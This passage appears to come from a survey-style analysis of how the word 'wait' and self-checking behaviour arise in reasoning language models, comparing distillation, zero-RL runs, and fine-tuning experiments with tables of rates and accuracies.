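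OpenAI's o1 came before both, and its origins are the least clear. OpenAI has said it trained the model with reinforcement learning, but it hasn't released the base model or the training data, so we can't tell whether o1 started from human-written traces or how often its base wrote "wait". OpenAI later released gpt-oss-120b, which writes the word 0.4 to 0.8 times per 1,000 tokens, depending on how much effort the user asks for. But it didn't release that model's base either, so the survey has no base-model rate to compare with these figures.

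Even a few published examples can spread a style. Yeo and colleagues studied o1-preview's public traces and sorted the steps into five kinds: clarifying the problem, breaking it down, solving a step, reflecting and answering. They then wrote prompts that led other models through these steps. In some prompts, they told the model to begin a new idea with "Alternatively,". The marker passed from OpenAI's model to the researchers, then into their prompts, and then into new traces for training a student model.

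This imitation worked less well than direct copying. Llama-3.1-8B solved 48.2% of MATH-500 after fine-tuning on the constructed traces, compared with 54.1% after fine-tuning on traces from the preview version of QwQ. The gap grew to seven percentage points when both models went through reinforcement learning. A list of a reasoning model's moves and opening words doesn't capture everything useful in its traces.

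#### Data that comes from reinforcement learning

A model can learn a word from training data in which the word is common only because of another model's reinforcement learning. Suppose a base model writes "wait" 0.1 times per 1,000 tokens, and reinforcement learning raises that to 5. Developers then fine-tune a second model on the first one's traces, and the second model writes "wait" 4 times per 1,000 tokens. It would be correct for a survey to list training data as the second model's source for the word, but without the first model's reinforcement learning, those traces would have contained one fiftieth as many uses.

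The result for the 14 fine-tuned models is compatible with this story. It is strong evidence about how those models acquired the word, but little evidence about who first made it common. The 14 models also aren't independent cases, because several of them learned from some version of DeepSeek-R1.

Even the step between teacher and student can involve selection. When Yeo and colleagues prepared traces for fine-tuning, they usually sampled many solutions to each problem and kept only those with the right answer. The simplest form of reinforcement learning in Tsilivis and colleagues' analysis uses the same filter, which there doubled the odds of a successful pattern in each round. If solutions with "wait" are right more often than the rest, filtering will make the word more common in the data before the student trains on it.

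Reasoning traces now pass between model families in ready-made training mixtures. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a 16-billion-parameter model that was mid-trained on Olmo 3's mid-training mixture. Its developers trained three versions, one with extra reasoning data from the same pool, and averaged the results. If the mixture supplied Olmo 3's "wait", the base version of Instella-MoE should write the word too. QwQ, which had gone through reinforcement learning, generated part of that mixture. The Instella-MoE base could therefore have learned the word from QwQ's output through ordinary next-token training, without any reinforcement learning of its own.

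## Can reinforcement learning create the word where it is missing?

In the runs that researchers have been able to check, reinforcement learning almost never gives a model the word "wait" if its base model lacks it. Kou and colleagues count 18 zero-RL runs from nine marker-free bases. In 17 of them, the final model still wrote "wait" fewer than 0.05 times per 1,000 tokens. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose by a median of 42.9 points in those 17 runs, and by about 41 across all 18. Seven of the runs show the range:

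| Base model | Training recipe | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | "Wait" per 1,000 tokens, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | Open-Reasoner-Zero | 10.8% | 91.4% | 0 | below 0.01 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | The survey's own GRPO | 16.9% | 76.0% | below 0.01 | 0 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | SimpleRL-Zoo | 21.4% | 75.8% | 0 | below 0.01 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | General-Reasoner | 61.6% | 75.6% | 0 | 0 |
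| Qwen3-14B | General-Reasoner | 79.2% | 85.2% | 0 | 0.04 |
| Qwen3-4B | The survey's own GRPO | 41.2% | 84.1% | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Qwen3-4B | General-Reasoner | 71.2% | 79.0% | below 0.01 | 0.29 |

Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B wrote "wait" four times in 2,379,766 tokens while solving more than 90% of the problems. Kou and colleagues trained the Qwen2.5-Math-7B model themselves, in a run they preregistered as a replication, and the final model never wrote "wait" in 967,101 tokens. The final models from their two runs on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B never wrote it either, and both reached about 74%. A model can therefore improve a great deal without writing "wait".

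The absence extends beyond MATH-500. Kou and colleagues also gave Qwen2.5-7B and its SimpleRL-Zoo version five other tests, including two years of the AIME and a set of university-level science questions. The trained model wrote "wait" at most three times on each. In the Mistral run, they found seven matches in 1.5 million tokens. The few genuine ones all read "But wait!" and came after the boxed final answer, and the rest were inside garbled text.

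Reinforcement learning could have favoured another word that does the same job as "wait". Kou and colleagues checked which reflective words opened sentences at the end of training in their three Qwen2.5-Math runs. "However" accounted for at least 99.6% of them in every run, and "hmm", "hold on" and "let me check" had not replaced "wait". This would fit the earlier three-option model, in which an existing habit is rewarded before a rare one can grow. But the figure is a share, so we can't tell from it whether "however" became more common during training, and the word often marks a contrast without any reconsideration.

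The 18 runs are not very varied, since 14 start from Qwen2.5 models, three from Qwen3 and one from Mistral. Qwen2.5 models could already recheck their work using other phrases, so using "wait" may have added little. The three Qwen3 runs also look different from the rest, because the word became more common at some point in all three.

### The exception on Qwen3

General-Reasoner is a zero-RL recipe for reasoning across many subjects. Kou and colleagues sampled Qwen3-4B-Base before this training and found one "wait" in 434,190 tokens. After the training, the model wrote "wait" 0.29 times per 1,000 tokens, roughly a hundred times as often. Most of these uses opened a sentence and introduced a correction, such as "Wait, there's a discrepancy here. Let's re-examine."

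The result holds up in new samples from the model. The rate was 0.37 per 1,000 at a lower temperature, and between 0.14 and 0.18 with three other random seeds. All are well above the threshold, though the word is still about twelve times rarer than in the typical model fine-tuned on traces.

The same recipe raised the rate on Qwen3-14B-Base from zero to 0.04, just under the threshold. On two Qwen2.5 models it produced no "wait". This suggests that something about the Qwen3 base models matters. The recipe seems to matter too, because Kou and colleagues' own GRPO run on Qwen3-4B-Base ended at 0.03. That run had reached 0.08 at steps 100 and 200, so it might have counted as a second exception if they had stopped it halfway.

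Their results therefore depend slightly on the threshold they choose. At 0.1 per 1,000 tokens, the count is still 17 out of 18. At 0.02, it becomes 15 out of 17, because the 14B model counts as having gained the word and one base model no longer qualifies as marker-free. None of these thresholds affects the runs on Qwen2.5 and Mistral, where the rate stayed below 0.01.

Kou and colleagues suggest that the word was latent in Qwen3-4B-Base, perhaps because the extra reasoning text in Qwen3's pretraining included traces. Traces could also have got into the data by accident, since Alibaba released Qwen3 a few months after DeepSeek published R1. But Alibaba hasn't released the data, so nobody outside the company can look for traces in it or train a comparison model without them.

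A partial test would be to plant errors in solutions and compare the probability that the Qwen3 and Qwen2.5 base models give to "Wait" as the next word. A higher probability in Qwen3 would support the idea of a latent habit, though it wouldn't identify the documents behind it. Repeating the General-Reasoner run would also help, because it is a single training run and, with a word this rare, a few lucky solutions early on could make a large difference.

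The exception is unexplained, but it is still evidence that reinforcement learning can make a nearly absent word fairly common. It is weaker evidence that reinforcement learning can introduce a word the base model never writes, because the base model wrote "wait" once in the sample and would probably have written it many times over a full training run.

### Earlier reports of emerging reflection

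In 2025, researchers reported that reflection emerged during training in three well-known attempts to reproduce R1-Zero's results. Kou and colleagues later found almost no instances of "wait" in models from all three, but the reports and the counts mostly describe different things.

In *DAPO*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) make the strongest claim on the least evidence. They trained Qwen2.5-32B with a modified version of GRPO and report that the model almost never checked its earlier steps at first but later began to reflect and backtrack. They conclude that reinforcement learning can produce entirely new modes of reasoning. As evidence, they print two excerpts, without word counts or systematic labelling of the model's behaviour.

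In one excerpt, the model is working on a tetrahedron problem and writes, "However, wait a moment, let's rethink about the dihedral angle". The other excerpt is a more convincing example of self-checking, although it doesn't contain "wait". The model calculates how many residents of a town own all four of certain items and gets 54.75, then writes that the number of people must be whole and changes its approach. The excerpts show that the trained model could reconsider, but not how often it did so or how often the base model would have done the same.

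Kou and colleagues measured fewer than 0.01 uses of "wait" per 1,000 tokens in the finished DAPO model, and they call the printed "wait a moment" an isolated case. The word was this rare even though DAPO should have made it easier for rare words to become common. Yu and colleagues had noticed that standard clipping holds back unlikely tokens, so they raised the limit on each update from 20% to 28%, and they also removed the KL penalty. With the looser limit, a word would need 27 updates at the limit to climb from 0.007 to 5 uses per 1,000 tokens, compared with 36 in the earlier calculation.

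Their sampling settings may have hidden some uses of the word. They followed DAPO's own evaluation settings, which limit the model to its most likely next tokens, up to a combined probability of 70%. This removes many words that the model would otherwise write occasionally. This restriction can't explain the whole pattern, because other models from the same base also lack the word, but it makes DAPO's near-zero rate less informative.

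In *Open-Reasoner-Zero*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5 models of four sizes and labelled a response as reflective if it contained any of five patterns: "wait,", "recheck", "retry", "alternatively," or "however,". Throughout training, correct responses with at least one of these patterns were longer than the average response. Around step 680, their length, the overall response length and the reward all began to rise faster. The researchers also read outputs from before and after that step and judged the later ones to be more reflective.

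The difference in length would appear even if the words were scattered at random. Suppose one of the five patterns appears on average once in 5,000 tokens. A response of 2,000 tokens would have a 33% chance of containing one, and a response of 500 tokens only about 10%, so the "reflective" group would contain more of the long responses. Counting the patterns together also hides which one is responsible. The final 7B model never wrote "wait" in Kou and colleagues' sample, so if reflective words did become common, they were probably others on the list. According to Kou and colleagues, the released code is also case-sensitive. If its patterns are lower-case, as in the paper, the count would miss every "Wait," at the start of a sentence.

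Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleRL-Zoo*, went further than the other two by measuring the behaviour separately from the words. They applied one simple reinforcement learning recipe to ten base models from the Qwen2.5, Llama, Mistral and DeepSeek-Math families. They then used GPT-4o to check the models' solutions to olympiad problems for backtracking, verification, splitting the problem into subgoals and working through cases.

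| | DAPO | Open-Reasoner-Zero | SimpleRL-Zoo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base models | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen2.5, 0.5B to 32B | Ten models from four families |
| Words counted | None | "wait,", "recheck", "retry", "alternatively,", "however," | "wait", "recheck", "retry", "alternatively", "however", "rethink", "try again" |
| Who judged the behaviour | The researchers, from examples | The researchers, from examples | GPT-4o |
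| "Wait" per 1,000 tokens in the Kou survey | Below 0.01 | 0 at 7B, below 0.01 at 32B | Below 0.01 in all nine models tested |

Zeng and colleagues compared the two methods directly on DeepSeek-Math-7B. During training, the share of responses containing any of the seven keywords stayed low and flat, while the behaviours that GPT-4o identified became much more frequent. They conclude that keywords are a poor guide to reflection.

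### Checking without the word

The Mistral-Small-24B run is the most useful of the 18 because both teams measured it. The share of solutions that GPT-4o labeled as containing verification or backtracking rose from almost nothing to about 50%. In Kou and colleagues' sample, the trained model still didn't use "wait" to change course. If the labels are roughly right, reinforcement learning can make checking much more common without making "wait" common.

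In one of the printed examples, the model is looking for two numbers, a and b, that satisfy an equation between polynomials. It tries b = 0, works out what a would have to be, and finds that the pair fails a second condition. It then writes, "Let's try another possibility", and reaches the correct pair, (−2, 1). This is real backtracking, since the model abandons one line of work for another. But it is a simple kind, because the model was testing a guess, b = 0, and rejecting a guess is easier than noticing a mistake in your own algebra.

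Other labels seem to be applied too loosely. Zeng and colleagues give an example of what they call implicit verification, in which DeepSeek-Math-7B finds the angle between two lines. The model works out the direction of each line, a dot product, two lengths and then the angle. The researchers describe this as recalculating intermediate results, but in the printed solution the model calculates each quantity only once.

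Their backtracking example for the same model is less clear. Partway through a problem about multiples of 3 and 4, the model correctly finds that a = 27. It then makes a mistake working out the other numbers, checks them against the question and gets an average of 23 instead of 42. It writes "Let's try again", picks two different numbers whose average happens to be 27, and answers 27 without ever finding the mistake. The check was genuine and the answer is right, but the check didn't produce the answer. Zeng and colleagues present this as a case their keyword list would miss, although "try again" is on the list.

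The starting point also exaggerates the growth, because some of the base models' printed responses barely attempt the problem. Mistral's answer to one question stops after "Step-by-step solution:" and a fragment of formatting code, and DeepSeek-Math responds to the question about the two lines by asking what it means. A model can't verify a solution it hasn't tried to write, so as training teaches it to write full solutions, GPT-4o will find more of every behaviour, including any that the model could already have shown with a better prompt. The researchers read through GPT-4o's labels but don't give an error rate.

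The behaviours were common in Qwen2.5-7B and 32B from the start and changed little. Several of the 18 runs in the Kou survey also started from these base models, so in these cases neither the word nor the checking became much more common.

Zeng and colleagues also show that a small amount of earlier training can limit what reinforcement learning does later. They fine-tuned Mistral-Small-24B on about 15,000 short, clean solutions before applying the same reinforcement learning as before. After 100 steps of fine-tuning, the model's verification, backtracking and working through cases all levelled off lower than in the run straight from the base model. After 500 steps, verification and working through cases declined late in training. The fine-tuned models started with higher accuracy than the base model but finished with lower accuracy. Since the reinforcement learning was the same, the fine-tuning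 must have caused the difference. We would expect this if reinforcement learning mostly selects among habits the model already has, and clean solutions make the checking habit rarer.

### How much of the accuracy gain is better reasoning?

The median gain of 42.9 points overstates how much the models learned about mathematics, because many of the base models score badly for other reasons. Qwen2.5-7B appears in the survey under three recipes, each with its own prompt and settings:

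| Recipe | Qwen2.5-7B before training | After training | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | 13.2% | 81.8% | 68.6 |
| SimpleRL-Zoo | 48.2% | 77.2% | 29.0 |
| General-Reasoner | 61.6% | 75.6% | 14.0 |

The final scores are within about six points of each other, but the gains differ by a factor of five. Most of the difference in gains comes from how well the untrained model performs with the prompt. Open-Reasoner-Zero's prompt resembles R1-Zero's and asks for the answer inside special tags. The reward program checks only the text between those tags, so a correct answer anywhere else gets no reward. Hu, Zhang and colleagues report that the base models often used the tags even without training, and learned to use them consistently early in training. The unfamiliar prompt may therefore hurt the base model's mathematics as well as its formatting.

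One of the 18 runs, One-Shot-RLVR, trained on a single problem and still gained 39.8 points. A model can't learn much mathematics from one problem, so most of that gain must come from using what the model already knew, including how to present an answer.

Some of the improvement is harder to attribute to format. With a better prompt and less randomness in sampling, Zeng and colleagues got 68.6% from the Qwen2.5-32B base model, but Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B's 91.4% is still almost 23 points higher. On the 2024 AIME, the base model averaged 4.5% over 32 attempts per problem in Zeng and colleagues' tests, while Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B averaged 48.1% in its developers' tests.

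Zeng and colleagues also compared Mistral-Small-24B before and after training. They gave each version many attempts at each competition problem and counted a success if any attempt was right. The trained model stayed at least 13 points ahead, even with 128 attempts. If the base model could solve the problems but formatted nine in ten answers wrongly, about 13 of its 128 attempts at each problem would still be formatted correctly, so formatting alone probably can't explain the gap.

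The claim that models can improve without "wait" still holds after this correction, but the improvement is smaller than 42.9 points. A typical run may gain closer to 10 to 25 points on MATH-500.

### Do the excluded runs matter?

Kou and colleagues excluded several runs under the accuracy and length rule described earlier. SimpleRL-Zoo's version of Qwen2.5-1.5B, for example, scored 12.6% against a published 59.0%. They also excluded DAPO because its developers had published no MATH-500 score. None of the excluded models writes "wait" at a rate near the threshold, so the exclusions are unlikely to have created a false pattern. Without the rule, the count is 22 out of 23.

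The exclusions narrow the sample. DeepSeek-Math-7B was excluded because it scored 19.2%, just below the required 19.8%. Mistral-7B also failed, which left Mistral-Small-24B as the only model from outside Alibaba. The survey's result is therefore firm for Qwen2.5 but only suggestive for other families.

### Would larger models or longer training make a difference?

All 18 runs use models of 32 billion parameters or fewer, while R1-Zero had 671 billion and Ring-Zero a trillion. DeepSeek's researchers had little success with their own small models, so self-checking might need a larger one. But the large runs don't show whether reinforcement learning can create the word, because DeepSeek-V3-Base could already write "Wait, I'm overthinking" before any reinforcement learning, and nobody has published a marker rate for Ring-Zero's base model. No one has yet reported a run on a very large base model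 known to lack the word.

Short responses may be another reason the word is missing, since a few hundred tokens leave a model little room to reconsider. Seven of the runs start from Qwen2.5-Math models, and Zeng and colleagues note that the 7B version can handle only about 4,000 tokens at once. SimpleRL-Zoo capped its training responses at 8,192 tokens, a quarter of R1-Zero's first limit. But length alone isn't enough, because "wait" was also rare or almost absent in the earlier comparison between DAPO's model and a distilled model, where DAPO's model averaged about 7,900 tokens on the 2024 AIME after training with a limit of 20,480.

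The length of training is a more serious objection. Kou and colleagues' own runs lasted 400 steps, and Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B's lasted 1,200. R1-Zero's lasted 10,400, and "wait" was still nearly absent before step 4,000. If DeepSeek had stopped at step 1,200, R1-Zero might have looked like another model that improved without the word.

Step counts are a crude way to compare the runs, however, because the runs sample different numbers of solutions per step. Open-Reasoner-Zero sampled 64 solutions to each of 128 problems, or 8,192 solutions per step, compared with R1-Zero's 512. Over the whole run it sampled 9.8 million solutions, nearly twice R1-Zero's 5.3 million, but made only about a ninth as many updates. Its last 100 steps also used problems that the model had solved in fewer than 4 of 64 attempts, where a useful recheck should have stood out.

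With so many solutions, the model very likely wrote "wait" at some point during training. If each solution had 500 tokens, the word would have appeared about 35,000 times at the ceiling rate calculated earlier for this base model. At a thousandth of that rate, it would have appeared only about 35 times, too few to reveal a modest benefit from using it. We can't tell from the final model's four uses which count is closer to the truth.

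DeepSeek's zero-RL run on Qwen2.5-32B, the base model for both DAPO and Open-Reasoner-Zero, may be the best available test of whether longer training produces "wait". According to Hu, Zhang and colleagues, the run took about ten times as many steps as Open-Reasoner-Zero needed to beat the resulting model. It isn't among the 18 runs in the survey. If "wait" is common in that model's solutions, the shorter runs probably stopped too soon. If the word is still missing, lack of training time becomes a much weaker explanation for its absence in the shorter runs.

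## What does reinforcement learning do to a pattern that is already there?

When a model already rechecks its work or writes "wait", reinforcement learning can make it do so more often, about as often or not at all. It more than doubled the rate of "wait" in one model and eliminated the word in another. Experiments on backtracking itself have more consistent results, and they provide the best causal evidence that the text a model is trained on beforehand affects how much reinforcement learning improves it.

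### Giving Llama the habit

In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) investigated why reinforcement learning improves some base models much more than others. They trained Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B on the number puzzle Countdown for 250 steps each, using PPO, a relative of GRPO that trains a second network to predict the reward. A right answer earned 1 and correct formatting earned 0.1. Both models started with similarly low scores. Around step 30, Qwen's responses became much longer and more accurate, and it finished at about 60%, compared with about 30% for Llama.

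GPT-4o-mini counted four behaviours in the responses of Qwen and Llama models: verification, backtracking, setting intermediate goals and working backwards from the target. Before reinforcement learning, Qwen showed more of all four than Llama did. Even a Llama model with 70 billion parameters rarely backtracked.

This comparison proves little by itself, because Qwen and Llama differ in many other ways. So Gandhi and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet solve 1,200 Countdown games, telling it which behaviours to use and which to avoid. They fine-tuned Llama on 1,000 of the resulting traces, then repeated the reinforcement learning. In another experiment, they continued Llama's pretraining on mathematical text instead.

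| What Llama trained on before reinforcement learning | Countdown result afterwards |
|---|---|
| Nothing extra | About 30% |
| Examples with an empty reasoning section | 30% to 35% |
| Examples with placeholder text as long as real traces | 30% to 35% |
| Traces with all four behaviours | Matched or exceeded Qwen |
| Traces with all four behaviours but only wrong answers | Same as with correct traces |
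| Mathematical text rich in the behaviours | Comparable to Qwen |
| Mathematical text with few of the behaviours | Limited improvement |

The evidence is causal because the researchers varied the examples Llama was trained on and kept the model and the reinforcement learning the same. The placeholder examples show that Llama needed more than training to write longer responses, and the traces with wrong answers show that it didn't need correct solutions. Llama benefited from examples of trying a combination, finding that it missed the target and trying another.

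We can't tell from the experiment which behaviour mattered most, because all five sets of behavioural traces included backtracking, so no version of Llama had learned only to verify. The experiment also doesn't rule out that a model without these habits could still acquire them, since unprimed Llama did improve and the runs lasted only 250 steps.

During reinforcement learning, the Llama model trained on traces with all four behaviours began to backtrack and verify more often, but it worked backwards and set intermediate goals less often. Each of these last two behaviours persisted when the traces had paired it only with backtracking. Whether a behaviour survives reinforcement learning can therefore depend on which other behaviours the model has learned.

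The pretraining experiment bears most directly on where the pattern comes from. Gandhi and colleagues first checked 200,000 documents from OpenWebMath and a similar collection, FineMath, and found that backtracking and verification were uncommon. They then sorted documents by whether they contained the behaviours and built two sets of 8.3 million tokens each.

However, Llama was trained on rewritten versions of the web pages. Qwen2.5-32B turned every document into a question, a first-person thinking section and an answer. For the set rich in behaviours, the researchers also instructed Qwen to include those behaviours in the thinking. The rewritten documents are more like the reasoning traces that developers add in mid-training than like a forum thread. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that data can prepare a model for reinforcement learning, but weaker evidence that ordinary web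 text does so.

### How much backtracking should the examples contain?

More examples of backtracking aren't always better. In *How Much Backtracking is Enough?*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) controlled the exact number of backtracks in each example. For Countdown and Sudoku, they used a search program, and each backtrack followed a wrong branch, returned to the last valid point and then continued on the correct path. For Arc-1D, in which the model infers a rule that changes one row of numbers into another, a backtrack meant trying a wrong rule first. They fine-tuned models on these examples and then applied reinforcement learning with no KL penalty.

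These are the final accuracies for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct:

| Backtracks in each example | Arc-1D | Countdown | Sudoku |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.1% | 38.6% | 11.8% |
| One | 92.1% | 59.4% | 20.8% |
| Two (five for Sudoku) | 89.3% | 57.7% | 32.1% |
| Three (ten for Sudoku) | 91.4% | 31.4% | 28.0% |

On Arc-1D, the easiest task, backtracking only hurt performance. One backtrack was best on Countdown, and Sudoku needed more. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct showed the same broad pattern, and one backtrack was also best in a repeat of the Countdown experiment on the newer Qwen3.5-2B. The exact numbers for Sudoku are less reliable, because the 3B Qwen model scored 28.9% with five backtracks but 0% with one or ten, which looks more like unstable training than a real advantage for five.

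On Countdown, Llama scored 63.0% after learning from examples with one backtrack, and the Qwen model of the same size scored 69.7%. After learning from examples with no backtracking, they scored 37.6% and 38.9%. Most of the gap that Gandhi and colleagues found between the two families therefore disappears when both models learn from the same examples, although the models here were instruction-tuned, not base models.

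Cai and colleagues also tested whether a trace only has to look like reasoning to be useful. In their earlier experiments, traces that led to wrong answers had still helped on most tasks. But when they shuffled their best backtracking examples so that each problem was paired with the solution to a different one, reinforcement learning produced almost no improvement. A trace can therefore contain mistakes and still help, as long as it is about the problem it is paired with.

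Without example traces, the 3B Qwen model's reward on Sudoku stayed at 0.1, the amount given for correct formatting. It never solved a puzzle, so there was no solution to reinforce. This is one of the clearest cases where data supplied something that reinforcement learning didn't find by itself.

### Models trained from scratch on known data

Both of these studies started from models whose original pretraining data is not public. In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) pretrained their own models, with 150 million and 1 billion parameters, on mixtures of open datasets. Three of the datasets contained mathematics solutions in recognisable formats. TinyGSM and OpenMathInstruct1 use two different styles of code, and OpenMathInstruct2 uses ordinary prose, so the researchers could tell from a solution's format which dataset the model was imitating.

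They then trained the models on GSM8K, a set of school-level math word problems, mostly with PPO. A base model trained on all three datasets wrote in a mixture of formats. Reinforcement learning shifted its output to one of them, usually within one pass through the training problems. Accuracy rose fastest during this shift. Training with GRPO had the same effect but was less stable.

Reinforcement learning usually moved the model to its most accurate format, but not always. In one mixture, 62% of the base model's solutions were in the OpenMathInstruct1 format and 28% in the TinyGSM format, and reinforcement learning moved the model almost entirely to TinyGSM. Zhao and colleagues then doubled the amount of OpenMathInstruct1 in pretraining. The new base model started with a similar split, and its TinyGSM solutions were still more accurate, but reinforcement learning moved it to OpenMathInstruct1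 and it ended up with lower accuracy.

The final format also depended on model size. With all three datasets in the mixture, the 150-million-parameter model ended up using TinyGSM's code, while the 1-billion-parameter model ended up using prose, even though prose was its least common format at the start. How often a base model does something therefore doesn't tell us whether it will become more or less common during reinforcement learning.

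Zhao and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning can standardise details that have no obvious bearing on the answer. They trained one model only on TinyGSM, where the programs begin with a short description in quotation marks. The base model sometimes used single marks and sometimes double ones, but during reinforcement learning it settled on one kind. This shows that training can change how a model writes even when the change itself earns no reward. Reinforcement learning might similarly lead a model to favour "wait" when it announces that it is backtracking, but their experiments didn't include backtracking.

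### Where "wait" becomes more common

The clearest example of reinforcement learning amplifying "wait" is the zero-RL version of Olmo 3, whose base model had acquired the word during mid-training. Kou and colleagues found that the word's frequency rose from about 5 per 1,000 tokens in the base model to 17.0 at step 1,900, then fell to about 12.7 in the released model. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 52.3% to 84.9%.

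The rate rose much less in MiMo-7B, whose base model already wrote the word. The table includes versions that were fine-tuned on traces before reinforcement learning.

| Model | Starting point for reinforcement learning | "Wait" per 1,000 tokens, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B, zero-RL | Base model | 5.07 | 12.68 |
| MiMo-7B, zero-RL | Base model | 4.95 | 6.62 |
| MiMo-7B | Fine-tuned model | 3.77 | 6.65 |
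| Phi-4 | Fine-tuned model | 1.56 | 2.58 |
| Olmo 3 7B Think | Fine-tuned model | 3.86 | 4.52 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B Think | Fine-tuned model | 4.52 | 4.23 |

The released Olmo 3 zero-RL model wrote "wait" in more places than the base model and also repeated it more often, as in "Wait, wait". About 12% of the base model's uses continued a chain like this, compared with 21% of the released model's. If we count each chain once, the rate still more than doubles, from about 4.5 to 10.0 per 1,000 tokens, so repetition explains only a small part of the increase.

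The increase was largest on the easiest problems. The rate rose from 4.62 to 17.10 per 1,000 tokens on GSM8K, but only from 5.03 to 7.37 on the 2024 AIME. We would expect the opposite if the model wrote "wait" mainly when it was having trouble. These figures exclude the longest attempts, which were cut off by the length limit, but the difference is large.

On one problem that the model solved both before and after training, the base model wrote "wait" 10 times in 2,162 tokens, and the released model wrote it 36 times in 2,764 tokens. The base model's uses included "Wait, is that correct?", which questions a result. The released model also wrote "Wait, 2 is 2/1", which only restates a number.

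The word's form also changed. The share of uses written as "Wait," with a capital letter and a comma fell from 88.9% to 37.5%, because the model often left out the comma. Sentences that began with the word shrank from an average of 11.8 words to 6.1. Like the quotation marks in the experiment by Zhao and colleagues, the comma can't have affected whether a program accepted the answer, so its omission probably came with some other change in how the model wrote.

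### Where it doesn't

Kou and colleagues trained the Olmo 3 base model for 400 steps, using GRPO without a KL penalty, to test whether reinforcement learning on this model always increases its use of "wait". The rate of "wait" fell to 0.81 times its starting value, whereas in the developers' own run it had risen to 1.58 times its starting value by the same step. Among responses that finished within the length limit, the figures were 0.93 for Kou and colleagues' run and 1.70 for the developers' run. The two runs had already diverged by step 200, so the developers' longer training doesn't fully explain the difference.

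A second run, with a small KL penalty, ended at 0.97 times the starting rate overall and 1.13 times among finished responses. Kou and colleagues call that outcome undetermined because the two measures disagree under the rule they set beforehand.

Leaving out the KL penalty can't by itself explain why the word didn't spread, because Xiaomi's developers also removed the penalty, according to *MiMo* (2025), and their model wrote "wait" more often after training. They also loosened the upper limit on each update and dropped problems that the model always or never solved. Either change could have helped useful but uncommon habits become more frequent, but nobody has tested them separately on "wait".

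How training treats solutions that hit the length limit could also matter. Ettinger and colleagues found that responses became longer on average when they stopped training on wrong solutions that had run too long. A model that is penalized less for running over the limit has less reason to avoid rechecking. These are only possible explanations, though, because the training recipes differ from one another in several ways and each result comes from one run.

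Reinforcement learning also changed Olmo 3 much less when it came after fine-tuning. The rate rose from 3.86 to 4.52 uses per 1,000 tokens in the 7B Think model and fell slightly in the 32B version. In the 7B model, the comma became more common again, rising from 55.0% to 78.2% of uses. One possible reason for the smaller change is that the fine-tuned models had less left to improve, because they already solved at least 90% of MATH-500. Another is that fine-tuning had given them a consistent way of writing traces that already worked.

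Reinforcement learning can still increase how often a model uses "wait" after fine-tuning, as it did with MiMo. The fine-tuned version went from 3.77 to 6.65 uses per 1,000 tokens, a bigger proportional increase than in the zero-RL version, although its accuracy rose by only two points. The two MiMo runs started at different rates but finished almost level, at 6.65 and 6.62. The training recipe and problems may have pushed both towards a particular amount of rechecking, but with only two runs, the similarity could be a coincidence.

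### A transplanted "wait"

We can't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning on the word "wait" in released models, because a model that writes it has usually learned much else from reasoning traces. Kou and colleagues therefore returned to their copy of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B that wrote "wait" 7.52 times per 1,000 tokens after fine-tuning on 512 traces. They trained it with the same GRPO recipe as in their zero-RL runs, having predicted beforehand that reinforcement learning would make the word more common.

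After 400 steps, the model didn't write "wait" once in 3,066,514 tokens, and its accuracy had risen from 41.0% to 77.6%. Two zero-RL runs from the same base model, with no transplanted word, had reached about 74%, so accuracy ended up similar whether or not the model had learned to write "wait" on the way.

Training could have removed "wait" simply by making the model finish within the length limit, if the longest responses also contained the most uses of the word. Before reinforcement learning, 48.4% of the model's responses hit the limit of 3,072 tokens and received no reward. Over the run, the average response shrank from 2,466 tokens to 767.

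Kou and colleagues tested this in two ways. In the version fine-tuned on only 64 traces containing the word, 18.5% of responses hit the limit, and "wait" still fell from 1.60 uses per 1,000 tokens to two uses in 2.5 million tokens. They also repeated the larger experiment with a limit of 8,192 tokens and counted only finished responses. The rate fell from 7.45 per 1,000 tokens to about 0.002, while accuracy rose from 43.9% to 68.2%. They had decided beforehand that a final rate below a fifth of the starting rate would mean training penalised the word itself.

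This makes length a much less likely explanation but doesn't rule it out, although Kou and colleagues say it does. At the start of the longer run, 23.3% of responses still hit the limit. Counting only finished responses afterwards doesn't change which responses training discouraged. At 7.45 uses per 1,000 tokens, a response of 8,192 tokens would contain about 61 instances of "wait", and training would make all of them less likely. To rule out length, researchers would need a seeded model that almost always finishes its responses within the limit.

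The drop was also far steeper than the two-option model from earlier would predict. In that model, a harmful word declines more slowly as it becomes rarer, because training penalizes it less often. For the frequency of "wait" to fall more than 3,000-fold in 400 steps, the model would require it to halve in about an eighth of the first step. This suggests that training didn't act on each use of the word separately. It may have moved the model away from the whole style of the seeded traces, much as the models in *Echo Chamber* moved from one format to another.

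The experiments with "Next," fit this reading. Kou and colleagues fine-tuned another copy of the model on the same traces, with "Next," in place of "Wait,". This made "Next," very common, and reinforcement learning then cut it too, but about 12% of the fine-tuned rate remained. In the runs seeded with "Wait,", where fine-tuning had not raised its rate so high, "Next," became nearly five times as common. If the model was returning to its usual way of writing solutions, it would still have some use for "Next," but not for "wait".

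### Why did the backtracking survive when the word didn't?

Gandhi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama to produce a pattern, which reinforcement learning then strengthened. When Kou and colleagues did something similar with Qwen2.5-Math, reinforcement learning removed the pattern instead.

The task is one likely reason. Countdown is a search problem with no standard method that leads straight to the answer. A player has to try combinations and can easily see when a total misses the target, so giving up on a failed combination is almost always worthwhile. Many competition problems do have a known method, and a model that has trained heavily on mathematics may do better by applying it carefully once. Results from Cai and colleagues support this, since examples of backtracking helped on Countdown and Sudoku but slightly reduced accuracy on Arc-1D.

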